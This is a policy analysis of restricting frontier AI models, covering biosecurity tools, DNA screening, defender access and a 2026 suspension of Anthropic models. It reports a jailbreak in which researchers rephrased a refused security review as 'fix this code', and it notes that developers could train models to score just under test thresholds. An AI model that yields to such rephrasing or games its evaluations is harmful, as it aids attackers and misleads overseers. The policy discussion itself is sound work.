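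The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. A government could draw a better line by applying the same logic to open models and exempting any that is no more dangerous than what people can already download. Amazon's Ergo would probably qualify today, since it trails Kimi K3.1 Pro on general ability, though a test of its hacking skills would have to confirm this. An open model with Astra's abilities would not qualify, and its developer would have to let officials test it before publishing the weights. The threshold would rise each time a foreign company published a stronger open model, so American developers would never have to wait for permission to release a model no more dangerous than one their competitors had already published.

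## Do biological risks call for different rules?

Unlike a software patch, a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop at best, and then people have to make it, distribute it and agree to take it. Wrongly releasing a dangerous biological AI model could therefore do harm that is much harder to undo.

Two kinds of AI system worry biosecurity experts. A general chatbot might guide a novice through laboratory work that normally takes years of training. A biological design tool, a model trained on genetic or protein data, mostly helps people who already have that training. Rules written for frontier models cover chatbots fairly well but miss most design tools.

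### Small models with no revenue

This group includes software that designs new proteins and models that predict how a mutation will change an existing one. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules and how they interact. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

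Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 of these tools that found safeguards in only 3%. Another study they cite rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the highest-performing tools therefore had high misuse potential and was free for anyone to download.

A compute threshold misses them because they are small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained several versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. Their largest had 3 billion parameters and learned from about 315 billion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb it needed about

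6 × 3 × 10^9 × 3.15 × 10^11 ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 operations.

That is one-eighteenth of the threshold for biological models in President Biden's rescinded order, and less than a ten-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. A few of the largest biological models, such as the genome model Evo 2, exceed the order's biological threshold. But a threshold low enough to cover the small ones would also cover many harmless models. A revenue threshold works no better, because many design tools come from university laboratories that give them away.

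A government could instead identify the tools with the greatest potential for misuse, require their developers to assess the risk, and limit access to researchers with relevant expertise. *From Turing to Tomorrow* lists this as one option for Britain. However, biological risk is harder to measure than hacking risk. Officials can watch a model break into a test network, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet links a protein model's scores to the harm someone could do with it.

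### What 153 novices could do

The best evidence on chatbots and novices comes from a laboratory study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 used the internet without AI.

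Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain that difference. A larger share of the AI group succeeded on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

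So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models most likely helped a little.

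A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project. But an attacker might use AI better than these participants, who had four hours of training with it. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. The trial ended in August 2025, several generations of models ago, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst case for frontier models.

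Most participants failed at practical work, which automation could make easier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner stresses that the study doesn't show that novices could use such a system for dangerous work.

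### The developers' judgements in 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

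In September Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities, though it said it was hard to be fully confident either way. That doesn't contradict the trial's result, because the model is much newer and the company chose to be cautious. A government could reasonably be just as cautious when it decides which hosted models need strong filters, since filters can be loosened later. It would need better evidence to keep a model from the public altogether.

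Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, mainly because of experts' experience working with it. Biologists gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. The model had few new ideas and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. In a less reassuring exercise, five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, so the model seems to have made up for much of the expertise the microbiologists lacked.

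These judgements are close calls, which worries some people who agree with them. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* document called the decision on CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the September decision, supports the conclusion but objects that the decision may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. It also finds no sign that Anthropic asked anyone outside the company to check the decision.

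In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but wants the company to state what score would have changed its decision. He points to a steady series of modest improvements and doubts that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden advance before it happened. One estimate did rise quickly. Graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to do the same work without it, up from 8.4 days for teams using the earlier Opus 5.5.

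OpenAI let an outside group, SecureBio, test its latest model before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological ability, but it did find a gap in the safeguards: with the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused to help evade DNA suppliers' checks. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its first findings four days after getting access, so a rule requiring outside tests of this kind would take developers little time. It also wouldn't depend on anyone agreeing where CB-2 begins.

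### Vetting the users of design tools

Companies that host chatbots already vet biologists much as they vet security engineers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5's filters at first blocked so much ordinary biology that Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August. The filters still block virology and toxicology. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites biomedical organisations to apply for the less restricted model.

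NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants something similar for design tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes restricting each tool according to its risk. Anyone could use a harmless tool, but only validated users could use one that might help to engineer a dangerous pathogen. NTI's Yassif says the approach should also make a tool's security features hard to remove. That favours hosting the riskiest tools over sending files to approved researchers.

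A hosted tool needs computers, identity checks and staff for as long as people use it, whereas a university laboratory can publish a file once and do no further work. When NTI published its framework in January 2026, it had not yet defined the risk tiers or built a platform to demonstrate the idea. A law requiring managed access before such platforms exist would in practice stop many academics from releasing their tools at all.

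Vetting also does little to stop qualified people with bad intentions. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". These scientists might well have passed a qualifications check. Because Anthropic hosted the models, it could see how the scientists were using them and cut off their access.

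### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Developers of some open design tools have tried to make the model itself less dangerous. Evo 2's developers, for example, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. Users can then download the model without being vetted.

In a 2025 study cited by Maiwald and colleagues, Black and others tested this protection by fine-tuning Evo 2 on the viral genomes its makers had removed from its training data. The fine-tuning improved some of the model's dual-use abilities. But the study couldn't show how much of the protection was lost, because nobody knew how capable Evo 2 would have been if the data had never been removed.

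Maiwald and colleagues trained matching pairs of protein models, one on all the data and one without viral proteins. Filtering weakened the models' predictions about viral proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For other proteins they improved 99% as much, so honest users outside virology lost almost nothing. But most of the lost performance on viral proteins came from one family of viruses, and filtering made almost no difference for some others.

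The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing data. Even the largest recovered its general performance on viral proteins after 12 to 20 hours on one advanced chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. By the rule of thumb above, this retraining took less than half a percent of the computing used in the original training. The cost rose with the size of the model, so filtering might become an obstacle for much larger ones. For now, it stops people who download a tool and use it unchanged, but not a trained researcher with a small budget and the right data.

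### Restricting the data, and the bird flu papers

If an attacker needs the right data, a government could control that data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses NTI's framework alongside a proposal in the journal *Science* to govern biological data instead of tools. Under tiered access, most data would stay open, and only approved researchers could use the small part that would give a model the most dangerous capabilities.

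Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this idea. When they removed only certain viral families from the training data, the model got worse mainly at those families and did not compensate by learning from other families. Controls on a narrow set of data could therefore work without damaging models in general. But most of the data relevant to protein models is already public and can't be withdrawn, so the controls would have to focus on data from new experiments, especially those that show which changes make a pathogen more dangerous.

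In 2011, the US government tried to keep such results from general circulation. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, the government's biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists who needed the details, for example to watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds, would receive them privately.

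The journals were willing to consider this if the government created a way to share the rest, but officials never got one working. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised papers and changed its advice, voting unanimously on Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper abroad. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

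The request delayed release of the details by about six months. It failed partly because the board could only advise, and partly because new information made the altered viruses look less deadly than early reports had suggested. The most important problem for today's proposals was that officials had no way to share the details only with vetted scientists, so they had to choose between denying them to everyone and giving them to everyone. A government that wants tiered access to data or design tools should set up the vetting before it asks anyone to withhold something.

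### Conditions on funding

The bird flu dispute had a more lasting effect on funding. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for results that others could misuse. The National Institutes of Health had funded both bird flu projects, so under such a policy officials could have raised the problem before the experiments rather than after the scientists had written their papers.

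The same method suits academic design tools. NTI's *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* calls on government funders to support platforms that host design tools with tiered access, which would also settle who pays for the platforms. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, plans to restrict the data and tools in its pandemic-preparedness system according to their risk. A funder can adopt such terms without a new law, but they don't bind laboratories that are privately funded or in countries whose funders don't impose them. This is a large gap because the tools come from 76 countries.

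### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, many of which check the customer as well as the sequence. A government can therefore intervene when DNA is ordered, whichever model produced the design, including a foreign one that people have already downloaded.

Microsoft's earlier finding that AI-rewritten proteins could get past this screening led to repairs. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four of the repaired programs on a harder problem, in which a customer splits an AI-rewritten sequence into short pieces. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), which is better than the US screening framework requests, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other methods. NTI is working on one, a standard label that DNA companies could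 use to learn what an AI-designed sequence is supposed to do.

Screening protects people only if nearly all suppliers do it, since an attacker needs just one supplier that doesn't. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusually broad American support for binding rules, from both parties and the industry, but notes that gridlock in Congress is an obstacle. Hopkins suggests using federal purchasing to set requirements. Foreign suppliers that want American customers might then adopt them too. Requirements are harder to apply to machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, because their owners don't have to order it from a supplier.

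Mandatory screening of DNA orders has the strongest case for coming first among these measures. It leaves researchers free to use any design tools, and it puts the burden on a limited number of companies that already handle the orders. It can't replace limits on chatbots, because a chatbot might help someone evade the screening or grow a pathogen without ordering any DNA. Governments should also weigh the benefits of access to AI. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that the ways AI can improve biosecurity deserve at least as much attention as the threats. Many of the people who could use AI for this purpose are virologists, and the public version of Fable still blocks their work.

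## Who should get access during a restriction, and who bears its costs?

A restriction aimed at other people also burdens the virologists whose questions Fable blocks. The size of such burdens depends largely on who may keep using the model. A government that restricts a model therefore needs a fair way to choose those users and a way to tell when the restriction has served its purpose.

### Giving defenders a head start

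Differential access means giving defenders a capability before attackers can get it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, introduced the term in 2025. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three levels. Developers should promote access to low-risk capabilities, even by publishing the model, and manage access to riskier ones by vetting users. They should deny access to the most dangerous capabilities by default, except to a few defenders. At that level, a government might run the model itself and test other organisations' networks for them.

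The think tank ranks defenders by how much damage a break-in would cause and by whether they have the staff and security to use a powerful model safely. The maker of a popular operating system comes first because it scores high on both. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note in *Beyond Glasswing* that Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which their 2025 report had suggested for such a group, all joined Project Glasswing.

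R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that finding and patching flaws is a better strategy than ranking users. Ee and Kraprayoon partly agree, comparing restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which helps only if somebody uses the time to make and distribute a vaccine. The two views conflict mainly over organisations that lack access to the model but could have used it to repair their own software.

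### Four ways to choose the users

A government can give access first to organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. The official US definition of critical infrastructure is too broad for this, since it includes shopping malls. Ee and Kraprayoon would start with energy, water, transport and communications, and would also consider how long each service takes to recover. Officials could instead favour security companies that already protect many organisations. For example, if 50 small hospitals get access but only one in ten has staff who can use it, five hospitals benefit. If a security company with 200 hospital customers gets access instead and improves protection at half of them, 100 benefit. But a hospital that can't afford a contract with that company gains nothing.

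Choosing partners by their security standards protects the model, because an attacker can steal access from any approved user. If each partner independently had a 1% chance each year of losing a login to an attacker, the yearly chance of at least one such loss would be about 40% with 50 partners and 78% with 150. If a strict standard cut each partner's risk to 0.2%, the chance with 150 partners would fall to about 26%. This supports the security requirements that Anthropic set for its new partners in June. But the organisations that fail to meet such requirements are often the ones that most need help.

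Letting anyone apply, as OpenAI's programme does, gives unknown researchers a chance of getting access. It also requires the most staff to process applications, and the forms will be easier for a large company with a compliance department than for a volunteer.

Officials can also write the list themselves, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did on 26 June when he approved more than 100 institutions for Mythos 5. They can use intelligence that companies don't have. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt) identifies this gap in the developers' own programmes. But outsiders couldn't tell how officials had chosen, and *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the next day that it was unclear which companies would get the model. Officials may also have their own interests. According to The Next Web's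 *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the White House cited computing capacity as well as security for its opposition, and apparently wanted to keep the model's abilities for the government's use.

These methods work better in combination. Secret intelligence can reveal that a partner has hidden links to a hostile state, but it is much less useful for deciding which water company needs help. Officials could therefore publish criteria based on role and security, take applications from everyone else, and keep the power to veto particular users.

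### Hospitals, volunteers and lone researchers

Many small organisations have got by with weak security because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that AI could allow far more attacks by doing work that used to need skilled people. A small hospital could then become worth attacking. *The Dual-Use Gap*, an essay on an online forum, points out that small organisations could lose out even if AI helps defenders more than attackers overall, because they may not get the tools or the expertise.

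Permission to use a model is little help to a hospital with no security team. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Hospitals also need their systems running all day, so they can't install every patch at once. They may benefit more from a cheaper tool that identifies the most urgent flaws and suggests temporary protection. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is investing more than $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One team is building digital copies of hospitals for testing. Ee and Kraprayoon want similar programmes for water utilities and ports, and they want publicly funded engineers to install the tools.

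Open-source maintainers can matter as much as large companies. Attackers recently inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a package that many AI agent systems rely on, to steal login details from anyone who installed it. But maintainers already receive more reports of flaws than they can handle, so finished patches and paid help would help many of them more than access to a powerful model.

Independent researchers often have the necessary skills but no institution to vouch for them. They are also numerous and hard to supervise, so they would probably be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities increased sharply. A secure online laboratory, where researchers use the model while the operator watches for misuse, would let more of them keep working.

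### What defenders and customers lost

The June directive made no exception for defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences when Anthropic switched it off. More than a hundred executives signed the open letter asking the government to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who led the effort, argued in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the order hurt defenders in the middle of a race, because Chinese open models were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing flaws.

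Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the research behind the order at Anthropic's request. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security problems, so they asked it to "fix this code" instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argues that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software. Events after the order partly support her. Anthropic's new filter blocks more harmless coding work, and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* adds that most affected organisations will never qualify for Mythos.

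The critics' argument has a weakness, because if older models could find the same flaws, defenders could have used those models too and would have lost little during 19 days without Fable 5. Losing Mythos 5 was more serious, because Anthropic rates it above every other model at finding and exploiting flaws, but only a few partners had it. The government could also argue that a short, mistaken pause does less damage than a major attack. That is a fair defence of acting quickly against the public model, but it doesn't explain why a trusted American partner had to stop repairing its own software.

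Moussouris had seen a similar mistake. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it covered sharing information about flaws and ongoing attacks. Moussouris served in the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work. An emergency order could include such an exemption from the first day.

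### Allies and foreign staff

A rule based on nationality can deny access to some members of a security team while their colleagues keep it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that this could slow patching and push people towards less visible workarounds. Lutnick partly addressed the problem by exempting the foreign employees of institutions on his list.

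Allied governments had less success. Britain spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos when the controls ended, although it already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Most countries had access to neither model. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes concern about a global gap between the few governments and companies with access and everyone else.

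The United States had some reason for caution. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists unauthorised Chinese access among the administration's reported worries, and each additional country given access adds people who could leak a login. But American companies also run foreign software, so if a German supplier can't use the best model to find flaws in its product, its American customers stay exposed too.

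Losing access overnight also gives allies good reason to build their own models, even if these may never match the American ones. RUSI notes that a group of companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. The G7 discussed access for trusted partners in June, according to Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI*, but the meeting ended without a clear result. An agreement could let each ally vet its own hospitals and software companies, while the United States kept a veto over particular users.

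### Lost revenue and the move to Chinese models

Nobody has published a good measure of what the suspension cost Anthropic. FutureSearch's pessimistic forecast of the company's value 90 days ahead was about $627 billion during the ban and rose towards $720 billion after it ended, while its middle forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's expectations, not actual losses. Weiss Ratings points out in its investment newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* that two revenue figures about ten weeks apart can't isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it.

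The effect on later releases may matter more. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, said in late June that the government had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both public by 9 July, so his assessment soon proved too gloomy. A legal expert described a more lasting problem to Bloomberg Government. Companies have less reason to volunteer for testing if they think officials will misread a test and shut their product down. Mandatory testing would remove that choice, but companies could still be slow to report weaknesses that officials hadn't found.

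It is also hard to tell how many customers the order drove to Chinese models. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reported a surge in June, when some Anthropic models were unavailable. But the shift had started months earlier. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese models had received more than 30% of US companies' traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, every week since 8 February, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. They were also 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading American models.

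OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, so they may not represent business in general. Spending data in Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) show a much smaller change. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share using services that offer open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Price therefore explains most of the shift better than the ban does. The ban may still have made customers doubt that American models would stay available, and a longer ban would have given them more time to leave.

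### Who gains from secret rules

The White House showed its August framework only to companies it had invited, giving them a chance to prepare that others did not have. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, led more than 25 organisations in asking President Trump to release the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen. They argued that secrecy disadvantages smaller and open-source developers and could entrench the largest companies.

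The administration could argue that only the largest companies make the models it wants to review, so a small developer loses little by not knowing the framework's details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that companies left out of the framework might even catch up faster because they face fewer obstacles. But some open-source developers fear that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". Trusted partners also get an advantage, because a security company with access to a restricted model may find flaws that its competitors miss, and can advertise that.

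Officials who choose the partners could also reward friends and punish critics. Conner, at the Center for American Progress, imagines the government giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing it to the Democrats, or a president holding back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested. Conner doesn't claim that either has happened, but suspicion can do harm even without proof. Senator Mark Warner asked whether security or the administration's hostility to Anthropic was the reason for the June order, CyberScoop reported, and nobody outside government could check. An adviser to leading AI companies told Politico that the companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells", afraid that pressing the White House for answers would bring export controls on them as well.

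Defenders of official control reply that private companies are no more accountable. Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners itself, and a company could just as easily refuse a competitor or a critic. Voters can't remove its executives, and applicants it rejects have no general right to an explanation. That is true, but a rejected customer can try another company, while a government can cut off access to every American supplier at once and threaten prosecution. Public rules, courts and elections are supposed to balance that greater power, but they do little good when the criteria are secret and an order ends before a judge can review it. The weak accountability of companies is therefore a reason to put obligations on them as well, but it is a poor defence of a secret government list.

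### Safeguards for particular costs

Most of these costs have a specific remedy:

| Safeguard | Cost it reduces | What it could have changed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for models and partners | Advantages for insiders | A small security company could have checked whether it qualified |
| Written reasons | Mistakes and hidden motives | Anthropic could have tested the evidence against Fable 5 sooner |
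| Deadlines for officials | Delays for developers and defenders | Glasswing partners outside the list would have known when to expect a decision |
| Appeal for rejected users as well as developers | Wrongly excluded defenders and foreign staff | A foreign engineer repairing a widely used program could have asked for an exemption |
| Independent review of the list | Favouritism | A reviewer with security clearance could have looked for signs of political choices |
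| Automatic expiry | Restrictions that outlast the danger | The controls would have lapsed unless Commerce justified renewing them |

If the published criteria include the exact test, a developer can train its model to score just below the threshold. Officials can reduce this risk by publishing the standard and the general method but keeping the individual questions secret. The coalition accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework.

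Appeals and reviews take time, which matters most in an emergency. Officials could restrict the public version immediately but let existing defensive partners keep their access unless there was specific evidence against them. Appeals would decide who joins or leaves the list of partners, without leaving every hospital unprotected in the meantime. Automatic expiry is the easiest safeguard to weaken because officials can renew an order out of habit, so each renewal should require new evidence, as some of the bills in Congress propose. Conner would go further and let Congress override a restriction.

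### When should a restriction end?

The June controls ended after Anthropic added a new filter and made promises about future models. Only the filter dealt with the jailbreak. If officials can add conditions after a restriction begins, they can keep a product off the market to win unrelated concessions. The order should state from the start what would end the restriction.

If the worry is a weakness in the safeguards, the restriction should end when they pass a new test. Requiring a perfect score would be too strict, so officials need a way to judge how serious the remaining jailbreaks are. Anthropic has proposed rating a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone can find it. On Moussouris's account, the June technique would score low on the first three,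 since weaker models could do the same thing and the researchers needed several manual steps. It would score high on the fourth, because anyone might think of asking a model to fix some code. That combination calls for a better filter rather than a shutdown. Because Anthropic wrote the scale, a government should have independent experts check it before using it in law.

If a restriction is meant to give defenders time, it should end when they have installed the most important patches. Officials would need to set the list of flaws in advance, because a powerful model will keep finding new ones and the restriction would never end if every flaw had to be repaired first. They should also count installations, since a patch protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. If an operator can't patch a machine, officials could accept disconnecting it from the internet instead. Gold Eagle,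 a federal clearinghouse that Moussouris describes as coordinating scans and setting priorities for repairs, could keep this record.

A restriction should also end when attackers can freely get an equivalent model, even if the patches aren't finished, because by then it mostly holds back defenders. The equivalent has to match the dangerous ability itself, in the same test, and be available without vetting or strong safeguards, so a rival's hosted model with good filters doesn't qualify. Officials can't predict when an equivalent will appear. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, in most assessments, China would match the hacking abilities of the new frontier models within slightly less than a year, if it hadn't already. That range is too wide for a fixed end date, so a short order that officials can renew is safer than a long one.

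By this standard, the argument for keeping Mythos 5 from the public became much weaker once anyone could download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable at hacking. A criminal might still find a hosted Mythos 5 easier to use than a huge model that has to be downloaded and run on expensive hardware. Officials who wanted to keep Mythos 5 restricted for that reason would have to show that the difference was large enough to justify denying defenders access to it.
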